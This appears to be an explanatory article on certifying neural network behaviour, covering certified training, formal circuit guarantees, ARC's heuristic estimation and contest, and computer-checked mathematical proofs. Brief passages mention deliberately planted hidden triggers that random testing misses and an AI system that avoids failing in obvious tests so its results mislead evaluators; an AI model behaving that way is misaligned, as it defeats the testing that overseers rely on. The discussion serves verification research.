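Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easy they are to verify. In the two-neuron example, the lead equals 0.3 + ReLU(x) for every x. A network that computes the lead with one neuron has an interval bound of exactly 0.3, while the original network's bound is −0.7.

Certified training uses this freedom. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example. Certified training also computes a worst-case bound for a region around the example, often by interval propagation, and adds a penalty if the bound is bad. In the two-neuron network, this penalty would favour replacing the weights 2 and 1 with, say, 1.2 and 0.2. The network still computes 1.2x − 0.2x = x, but the interval bound rises to 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive, so interval propagation alone can now certify the network.

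ReluSplitter, a program that Kaulen and colleagues describe, does the opposite by rewriting a network as an equivalent one that is harder to verify. For example, if z lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) equals z and needs no splitting. But it could also be written as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which has two neurons that may each need splitting.

Certified training can reduce a network's ordinary accuracy, because some functions depend on cancellation. Take the function 1 − |x| for x between −1 and 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. A network can compute it as

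1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Interval propagation gives 1 − |x| a lower bound of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although the true minimum is 0. No choice of weights in a network with one hidden layer makes this bound exact. As x increases, each neuron's contribution either never falls or never rises. For the bound to be exact, every contribution would have to reach its minimum wherever the function does, which is at both ends of the range. Each contribution would then have the same value at both ends and so be constant, but constants cannot add up to 1 − |x|.

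The problem is less serious over a smaller region. For x between −r and r, the true minimum of 1 − |x| is 1 − r, while the interval lower bound is 1 − 2r. The error is r, so training for guarantees over larger regions creates a stronger incentive to flatten the peak. Exact layer-by-layer bounds in a network without nonlinear steps require Mao and colleagues' condition on signs, which also leaves far fewer functions to choose from.

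Designers can use the penalty sparingly, as one of the competition's two vision transformers shows. Both had adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to each example and trains on the changed examples. One also had an interval penalty with a weight of only 0.01. It classifies 62.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 59.8% for the other. These figures don't establish that the penalty leaves accuracy intact, because the network with the penalty also has an extra layer, uses smaller image patches and was trained against smaller changes. Kaulen and colleagues also include a fairer set of networks for studying the effect on verification, with one architecture trained in three ways on each of three datasets.

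Some proofs remain hard even after certified training. The 2026 competition included 60 problems on six networks under the heading "challenging certified training" and allowed an average of six minutes per problem.

### Reducing noise in an explained network

Certified training does not require an explanation of the network, but a developer who has one can target the training more precisely by shrinking the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out.

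The most direct method is fine-tuning, or training the finished network a little further, with a penalty on the residual. Even a modest reduction could help a lot. In the largest-number network, halving every entry in the four leftover attention matrices would cut their worst-case bound of 97 by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, to about 6, which is slightly less than the difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

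Removing this noise might not hurt the network's performance. Gross told Filan that replacing the attention table with only its strongest component probably improves it. The Topos Institute slides from October 2024 list fine-tuning as one possible answer to the open problem of noise. By the interview in March 2025, Gross was advising projects that were trying fine-tuning, but had no results to report.

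Fine-tuning cannot simply remove noise that comes from a useful part of the network. A network may store many features as directions in the same space, and a feature that matters for one task slightly disturbs the others. Gross suggested choosing the directions systematically so that a proof can establish how much they overlap without comparing every pair.

Mathematicians already know suitable sets of directions. In 1,024 dimensions, one such set combines the 1,024 coordinate axes with the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose columns are all perpendicular. After the columns are scaled to length 1, each overlaps every axis by exactly 1/32 in absolute value, and all other pairs are perpendicular. The size of the overlap is therefore known for all of the roughly two million pairs without checking each one. Among 2,048 random directions, the typical overlap is also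 about 1/32, but the largest would be about five times that, and finding it would normally require checking the pairs.

Even when the overlaps are known, the disturbances they cause can add up or cancel, depending on their signs. If k other features are active, each with strength 1, they can disturb a given feature by as much as k/32. A proof can therefore show that a feature of strength 1 survives if fewer than 32 others are active. With 100 others, the disturbance could reach about 3.1, although it would typically be about 0.3 if the signs were random. Gross suggested that proofs about larger networks would probably need systematic directions, but did not describe a test. Such a test would also have to show that a network can learn to use the prescribed directions without losing accuracy.

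Another idea is to add random noise to the network's activity during training, so that it cannot rely on weak hidden signals. But many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If 1,024 neurons carry matching signals of 0.01, the total is 10.24, while independent noise of size 0.1 in each neuron adds up to only about 0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2. The combined signal is still clear, even though each neuron's signal is ten times weaker than its noise. For the total noise to match the combined signal, each neuron would need noise of about 0.32, which could also hide useful signals.

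None of the compact proofs described so far used a network trained with added noise. If the developer switches the noise off after training, a proof still has to bound the weights that remain. If the noise stays on, the network's output is random and the certificate can only give a probability.

Quantising rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values, which can remove small weights. If the permitted values are multiples of 0.05, a weight of 0.01 becomes zero and contributes nothing to the residual. But rounding can move an important weight by up to 0.025, which creates new noise unless the idealised model's weights are permitted values.

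Researchers have trained and tested heavily quantised networks, but not to remove noise from a network that has been explained. The competition includes three traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all 1 or −1. The two that also have a few ordinary weights classify 96.5% and 95.3% of German signs correctly, while the fully binary one classifies 81.5% correctly. The fully binary network also uses smaller images, so quantising may not explain the whole difference. Binary weights would be a poor choice for removing noise, because a weight with no useful role cannot become zero.

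Retraining might restore some of the accuracy lost to rounding. Gross told Filan that restoring a quantised network to its original accuracy takes a tiny fraction of the data needed to train it. That makes it plausible to round a network, retrain it briefly and round it again, but it doesn't show that the final network would be easier to certify.

### Guarantees for circuits and attention heads

Two papers from 2026 use verification methods to check explanations. They could help a developer decide which parts of a network to keep.

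*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The usual test fixes everything outside the circuit at constant values and checks only a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit's output to stay within a stated distance of the full network's output for every input in a region around the chosen examples.

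To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to bound the difference between the two outputs. A second test lets the activity outside the circuit take any values that the full network could produce for some input in the region. This resembles Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation but excludes combinations of values that no input in the region could produce.

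The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. One pass needs about as many proofs as there are components. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed may take the square of that number, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the network.

Even then, the circuit may not be as small as possible. For example, two of its components may cancel each other. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although removing both would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define stronger kinds of minimality that rule out such pairs.

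On standard vision models from the verification literature, the method found circuits with much stronger guarantees than those found by sampling. Some of the circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after extremely small changes to the input. A developer could also use the circuit in place of the network. The discarded parts would then be constants, so there would be no residual to bound.

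Zhang and colleagues study attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Their method tracks how the attention scores depend on shared input changes and uses the fact that attention fractions sum to one. Suppose the fractions for three positions lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. If a proof treated these ranges separately, the first two fractions could both be 0.5, so it could not show that the first position gets the most attention. But the lower limits sum to one, so the only possible fractions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

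Zhang and colleagues used the method to distinguish two attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. Earlier research had labelled both heads as detectors of repeated names. They tested 60 sentences, allowing each number representing the input words to change by 0.0005. They could prove that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one.

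These neighbourhoods are too small to cover replacing a single word. Even if they were two to four times as large, they would reach only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The proofs also become weaker as models grow. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, the method certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

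The results for the first layer use formulas that hold for every permitted change. For later layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sample can miss the worst case, so the results for later layers are not certificates in the strict sense.

The method could still guide changes to a network. In a small model, a standard sensitivity measure identified one of two attention heads as the one to remove. That head was the one that followed a repeated word when the input changed. Removing it made the model less accurate on harmful inputs, while removing the other head did not.

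### What a certificate for the new network covers

A certificate for a retrained network does not apply to the original. This matters mainly when the aim was to understand the original rather than to use the new network. A verifier can partly link the two by using the paired construction of Hadad and colleagues to bound the difference between them near chosen examples. Later retraining also requires a new certificate, but with the method of Gross and colleagues this only means running the computation again.

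The changes may also make the network less capable, and the loss could be too great for a general-purpose model. Gross told Filan that proofs about large deployed models are unlikely unless developers train the models to be more interpretable. Gross thought this might be worthwhile where the stakes are high enough.

Training can also produce a network that meets the bound without working as the explanation describes. The theorem is still true, but the bound is then poor evidence for the explanation, especially if it comes from a general verifier that doesn't use the explanation. Comparing the weights with the idealised model by computation is a better test, because the network can score well only if it matches the model in the ways the proof uses. Researchers should also choose the theorem before training, because a network trained to satisfy a guarantee around certain examples may behave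 differently elsewhere, and the certificate would not reveal this.

For critical systems, Gross suggested replacing the network with an ordinary program. Developers would simplify the network and work out how it operates, then have an AI system write a program that follows the same principles. The proof would be about this program, which could be much smaller than the network and would contain no unexplained weights.

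## Replacing the worst case by samples or assumed randomness

If nobody can explain the residual or train it away, a developer can give up the worst-case bound. They can run the network on random inputs to get a statistical guarantee, or estimate the residual's likely effect by assuming that its terms behave like random numbers. Neither method gives the certainty of a certificate, and they fail in different circumstances.

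### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of all inputs. The chance that 10,000 independent random inputs include no failure is

(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000p).

If p is 3 in 10,000, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. A network with a higher failure rate would pass a test of 10,000 random inputs less than 5% of the time. So if the test finds no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

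This argument requires no understanding of the network, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of possible inputs. For Gross and colleagues' transformers that read lists of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations. Running one of them on 10,000 random lists takes about 2^41 operations, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. If the network got every list right, the test would put its accuracy above 0.9997 with 95% confidence, while the cubic proof certifies an accuracy of at least 0.884.

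Rarer failures take more test runs to detect. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. A test of 10,000 inputs would miss a failure that rare 99.999% of the time, but at that rate a system that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Random testing would almost certainly miss the coin-toss trigger described earlier, but anyone who knows the list of tosses can enter it. AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests, points out that a capable AI system may avoid failing in obvious test cases. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, however many tests it passed.

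### Combining a proof with spot checks

We could use a proof for the structure and random checks for the residual. Suppose we have proved that the idealised model's lead is at least 5 points on every input. We then draw 10,000 random inputs, measure how far the residual moves the lead on each, and never find a shift above 0.2. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs have a larger shift.

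So far this is no better than running the network on the same inputs and counting wrong answers. But we also know that a wrong answer would need a shift 25 times as large as any in the sample. If large shifts became rare as quickly as they do in a bell curve, one of that size would practically never happen. The sample can't show that they do, because a hidden trigger would be an exception, so we have to prove or assume it.

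A safer combination uses the proof to narrow where failures can occur. For lists of four numbers, the cubic proof certifies about 95.3% of lists, so any wrong answers must be among the other 4.7%. If 10,000 random lists from that 4.7% produced no failures, the overall failure rate would be below about 1.4 in 100,000. Drawing the 10,000 lists from all possible lists instead would give a limit about 21 times higher.

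The real networks get about 0.08% of lists wrong, so an ordinary sample of 10,000 lists would contain about 8 failures. A sample of the same size from the uncertified lists would contain about 170, which would give a much more precise estimate of the error rate. None of the compact proofs in earlier sections uses either combination.

### Assuming randomness until someone finds a pattern

In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes treating the unexplained parts of a network as random by default. An estimate of the network's behaviour then has to account for any pattern that someone points out. ARC calls such an estimate, together with the reasoning behind it, a heuristic explanation.

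ARC uses the digits of π as an example. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but treating the digits as uniformly random leads to a guess of 1/10. That guess would change if somebody discovered that zeros become rarer further along. A proof would have to rule out every such possibility, which nobody knows how to do.

In the earlier example of 1,024 small terms, the worst case is a shift of 10.24. A heuristic explanation that treats the signs as coin tosses gives an estimated shift of about 0.32. If someone then finds a group of inputs on which all the signs agree, the estimate for that group rises to 10.24.

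Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. In some image classifiers, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later neuron that also detects curves, and researchers conclude that the first helps activate the second. Unless somebody finds another neuron that cancels this effect, they assume without proof that none does.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried the approach on the network that finds the largest number in a list. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher, wrote an estimator that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that his estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. Unlike a proved lower bound, however, an estimate can exceed the true accuracy.

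### Measuring an explanation in bits

Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by the length of the proof it allows and the tightness of the bound. ARC replaces these two measures with one, which it calls surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once we know it.

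ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each of those outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output then carries only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, so all 256 carry about 106 bits.

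The NOT gates also follow a pattern. In the first layer, whenever an input has a NOT gate in one half, it has none in the other. In later layers, the two halves have NOT gates in the same places. Recording this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding positions. The two halves now tend to disagree, although this tendency weakens by half at each layer if the AND and OR gates are random. The chance that both halves output FALSE falls from 25% to about 21.9%, which barely improves the total.

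The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. This takes seven more bits and completes the explanation. "Not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B", so swapping the gates and reversing the inputs reverses the output. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, which makes the final OR TRUE as well.

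| Patterns noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| And the NOT gates correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| And each AND corresponds to an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full explanation is a proof, but the first two only make TRUE more likely. On its own, the second pattern saves less than a tenth of a bit, yet the proof depends on it. Someone who kept only the patterns that brought an immediate benefit could easily miss it.

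ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer built the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there is no further pattern to find unless one arose by chance. For a trained network, the amount of selection is how strongly training selected the weights. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available.

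### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC estimates a network's average output in this way using an algorithm called cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance when several quantities vary together. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero.

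The algorithm starts from the distribution of the inputs, which here are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, exact formulas give the new cumulants. The ReLU is harder because the cumulants after it depend on the full shape of the distribution before it. The algorithm approximates the distribution of each neuron's input as a normal distribution with small corrections, and calculates the cumulants after the ReLU from that. It repeats both steps for every layer and uses the final mean as its estimate, without running the network on any input.

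A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Let the output be

ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) ).

After the first ReLU, each neuron has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. These values are exact up to rounding, because the inputs follow a bell curve. The difference between the two neurons has mean 0 and variance 0.68. If it also followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.40 × √0.68 ≈ 0.33. The true average is 0.28, because both neurons output zero for a quarter of all inputs and so their difference doesn't follow a bell curve.

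In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, which brings the distribution of the total much closer to a bell curve. Tracking the third and higher cumulants corrects much of the remaining error. The table of third cumulants for 1,024 neurons has over a billion entries, so in practice the algorithm has to store it in compressed form.

### Faster than sampling for random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) showed that an improved version of this algorithm can need fewer operations than sampling. The networks are untrained MLPs with random weights. To estimate the average output with a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations for a network of width n and fixed depth, so the total is about n²/ε². The new algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, which makes it faster by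 a factor of about n.

That result holds for sufficiently wide networks and a certain range of ε. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also describes tests at a realistic size, with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers. The algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than 1/100 of the operations. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code for real hardware.

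The advantage can be greater for rare events. Sampling with N runs is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With about the same number of operations, the new algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. With the computation needed for 10,000 runs, that would mean estimating a probability of one in a million.

ARC hopes to use such estimates to find dangerous behaviour that never appears in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would record structure as training adds it to a network, and use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. They would then train the network to lower that estimate, even if no sample had shown a failure.

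These are mechanistic estimates, deduced from the weights rather than from sampled runs. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or any part of it. Splitting a network into simple parts is not enough, because harmless parts can combine to do something harmful. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore add up terms that we have no reason to think are correlated.

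Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, set out the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any kind of network and any computing budget, some mechanistic estimator, given suitable advice about the structure, is at least as accurate as sampling. ARC has also found estimators that compete with sampling outside neural networks. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, cover problems such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, where again nothing has been trained.

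### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activity stays close to a bell curve and only the simplest deviations matter much. Training can make particular complicated deviations important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that the algorithm could receive this information as advice, which a second algorithm would update after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, where random networks are the base case and updating the advice is the much harder inductive step.

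The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, shows how far away this is. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ take different positive values in each of six regions. In four regions, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. The resulting error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same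 precision.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC did roughly as well as sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

This approach failed on a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that five neurons compute the largest number so far, in some cases leaving out one of the recent numbers. ARC extended this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time. But it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one, and it had no way to deal with the errors in its approximations.

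In January 2026 ARC therefore had no mechanistic estimate for this network that could compete with sampling, and said that finding one would be a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to match because 10,000 runs measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC set the problem as an open challenge. An entry has to match sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, because an estimate for a single network could be right by luck.

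### The 2026 estimation contest

In June 2026, ARC also launched a contest with AIcrowd, inviting others to improve on its methods for random networks (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Each entry had to be a program that estimates a random MLP's average output from its weights within a fixed number of operations. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

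In the first phase, which used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the entrants' reports and found that the strongest published entries chose their inputs systematically. One popular choice uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, in which any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly 1/16 in absolute value. The axes and Hadamard columns in the previous section are a small example of this arrangement. One team found that independent random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of 128 of these sets.

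The same team produced the best new cumulant method. The method cut the squared error by 77% compared with tracking third cumulants in the usual way, but the error was still nearly eight times that of systematic sampling. The team then combined the two approaches, using a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct the sampled average, which reduced the error of its sampling method by about 18%.

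For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to give cumulant methods a better chance. This seems to have worked. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a contestant's cumulant method, which scored about 200 times better than pure sampling and was in tenth place on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the code under the contestant's direction.

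Calculating the fourth cumulants in full for that method required too much computation, so 504aldo approximated most of them by multiplying the covariances by one fitted number per layer. This roughly halved the squared error, but nobody has explained why it works. 504aldo also did not know what methods the leading entries used.

Submissions closed on 17 October, and AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running each team's final entry on unseen networks. The organisers do not appear to have published a final ranking by early December, so the winning method is unclear. All the networks had random weights, so the result would not show whether any of these methods works on trained networks.

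### When the assumption of randomness fails

The most obvious objection to a heuristic estimate is that a newly discovered pattern can overturn it. In the earlier example, two random-looking rotations undo each other. Assuming they are unrelated gives an estimate close to zero for each diagonal entry of their product, but these entries are all 1.

ARC accepts that its estimates are open to revision. It hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure, but it is hard to know when it has searched enough. Surprise accounting gives a partial test, since an explanation that leaves far more surprise than training could account for is missing something. In number theory, a finite check can sometimes replace an unproved assumption, as Platt's did in the three-primes proof, but there is no obvious equivalent check for a neural network.

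Hidden structure is a more serious problem, because someone may have put it there deliberately. An estimate that treats the weights as random could be accurate about how rarely random inputs activate a hidden trigger without revealing that someone can activate it on purpose.

ARC's answer is to build the explanation while the network is training, so that it records structure as it forms. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimate if it has the history of how training or selection produced the weights. A company that downloads a finished model usually doesn't have that history, in which case the conjecture doesn't apply.

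There is also no general theorem about how accurate these estimates are. The May 2026 result concerns the average error over random weights, so it gives no bound on the error for any particular network. ARC had hoped to make the matching sampling principle precise by replacing the vague word "mechanistic" with a formal property that AI systems could search for.

The property concerns how quickly the error falls as the computing budget grows. With a budget of N runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N. The sum of these errors over all budgets is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum stays finite. It found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas.

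After about six months, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC has checked in Lean. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that the main conjecture is therefore very likely false. They describe the counterexample as a small setback for ARC's wider programme. It does not affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimate as good as sampling.

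Another weakness of the formal property was that systematic sampling, which isn't mechanistic, often satisfies it. Searching for methods with this property could therefore have led back to the kind of sampling that did well in the first phase of the contest.

### Proofs or estimates for large networks

ARC supported the work of Gross and colleagues but thinks that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, because it considers the standard of proof too strict. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the worst-case bounds on these terms soon exceed the slack.

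Gross was less pessimistic in the interview with Filan. He had not run into a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, though he expected developers would first have to train large models to be more interpretable.

When the unexplained residual is patternless, a heuristic estimate can come much closer to the true accuracy than a proved bound, as it did for the largest-number network. But Gross's preliminary evidence from other small networks suggests that explanations seldom leave a patternless residual. If that is typical, assuming randomness would rarely make up for a poor explanation, and researchers would have to find the missing structure whether they wanted a proof or an estimate.

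## Getting the certificate believed

A certificate is useful to other people only if they can check it or have good reason to trust someone who did. Referees can read a written argument, but they can't follow billions of steps of arithmetic, so mathematicians took years to accept some landmark computer-assisted proofs. They eventually learned to check such proofs without following every step, and most of their methods also work for neural networks.

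### The four colour theorem

Robertson and colleagues give two reasons why mathematicians never fully accepted Appel and Haken's 1976 proof. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and the part meant to be checked by hand was so tedious that, as far as Robertson's group knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of the discharging argument and found errors, which Appel and Haken corrected.

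Robertson and colleagues thought the computer might be a necessary evil, but they were more disturbed by the unchecked handwork. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2023) writes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that people instead worried about errors in the program and hardly at all about the ten thousand neighbourhoods examined by hand. Laurel Appel found about 800 mistakes in the written proof, so it deserved suspicion too.

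In 1993 Robertson and colleagues tried to read the old proof but soon gave up, because checking reducibility alone would have meant writing new programs and typing in about 1,400 graphs. They spent a year making their own proof instead, and wrote its unavoidability argument in a form that a person could check in a few months or a computer in a few minutes.

Readers still had to trust that the programs did what the mathematics required. Georges Gonthier removed this weakness by putting both the argument and the computation into Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, as he describes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*. To confirm that he proved the right theorem, a reader needs to study only about 230 lines, 200 of which define the real numbers. Coq checks the other 60,000 or so.

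Those few lines need care. Suppose four square countries meet at a point and a fifth country surrounds them. If touching at a corner counted as sharing a border, all five would border one another and need five colours, so the theorem would be false. Gonthier's definition of "adjacent" therefore excludes corners.

One still has to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that built Coq. But none of these is specific to the four colour theorem, and people constantly test them on other work, which doesn't happen with a program written for a single proof.

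### The Kepler conjecture and the Lorenz attractor

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. A panel of twelve referees began to review it and ran a seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest for three years. Every assertion they checked in detail turned out to be essentially correct, but the proof had too many inequalities, with too little pattern among them, to check them all. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct, a figure that described their confidence and was not calculated.

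Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. The amount of code was part of the problem. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales had written over 50,000 lines and Ferguson 137,000, while Robertson and colleagues' program for the four colour theorem had fewer than 3,000.

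Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for the nonlinear inequalities to compare the results. Independent replication is good at catching coding mistakes, because two people seldom make the same one. It is much less effective at catching errors in the underlying mathematics, which both programs would share.

In January 2003, frustrated with the delay, Hales announced the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. Most of it uses the proof assistant HOL Light, in which only a kernel of a few hundred lines can create a theorem. The kernel contains ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms. Other parts of HOL Light can propose steps but can't create theorems, so a bug in them may block a proof but shouldn't produce a false one.

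Flyspeck finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof scripts. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of the "main estimate", a result about what a counterexample would have to look like. They also found a bug in the program that lists the tame graphs. It had not affected the original proof, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs. They formalised the revised proof, so they do not claim that the 1998 version is free of errors.

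Other people then repeated the checks. A team at Radboud University spent about 9,370 processor-hours on the nonlinear inequalities and got identical results. Mark Adams exported the main part of the proof from HOL Light and replayed it in HOL Zero, a related system designed to be especially trustworthy.

Hales considers one statement, which the team translated by hand, the weakest link. Isabelle checked the list of tame graphs, HOL Light checked the rest, and no tool could transfer the theorem from Isabelle to HOL Light. The translation needs no mathematical insight, but a mistake could mean that the HOL Light proof relies on a statement that was never proved in Isabelle. Davenport and colleagues point out that even the formal proof spent three years with referees.

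For the Lorenz attractor, Fabian Immler used Isabelle to prove that a new, general program for following solutions of differential equations is correct, then ran it on Tucker's original data. Because he did this instead of verifying Tucker's own program, the check was an independent replication as well as a formal proof. It covered the computation but not Tucker's analysis of the region around the origin, which was still proved only by hand.

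### A proof nobody can read

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem without finding a reason for the answer that a person could understand. The problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are about 10^2355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so trying them all was impossible.

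Heule and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two conditions: at least one of the numbers is red, and at least one is blue. The solver derives new conditions from old ones and records each in a log.

A much simpler program can check the log. Suppose the conditions "A or B" and "A or not B" are already in it, and the next line is "A". The checker sets A to false. Then B would have to be both true and false, which is impossible, so the new line is correct. The log ends with a contradiction, which proves that no colouring works.

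The full log takes up 200 terabytes, and Paulson notes that people can survey only tiny parts of it. Mathematicians can still accept the result, because a bug in the solver would produce a line that fails the check. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the proof with a checker they had proved correct in Coq. Hales and colleagues also checked the output of unreliable searches. For the nonlinear inequalities, an informal program found a way to divide each box, and HOL Light then proved the inequality on every piece.

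The search for a projective plane of order 10 also shows why the log matters. Such a plane would be a table of zeros and ones with 111 rows and 111 columns that satisfies certain rules. A computer search in 1989 found that none exists, and an independent search in 2011 reached the same result, but neither left a log for others to check. Curtis Bright and colleagues later solved the problem again with SAT solvers that produced logs. They reached the same conclusion but found inconsistencies in both earlier searches.

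A network certificate could likewise be trustworthy without being understandable. But an explanation of the network shortens the proof, which makes a slow, reliable checker easier to use. For the largest-number network, a checker running 10,000 operations a second would take about an hour to check the cubic proof, which needs 2²⁵ operations, and about 450 years to check the brute-force proof, which needs 2⁴⁷.

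### False proofs that Lean accepted

AI systems now write formal proofs much faster than people can read them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days. OpenAI's proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an external force also came with a Lean version. Confidence in proofs of this size depends heavily on Lean's kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a serious bug.

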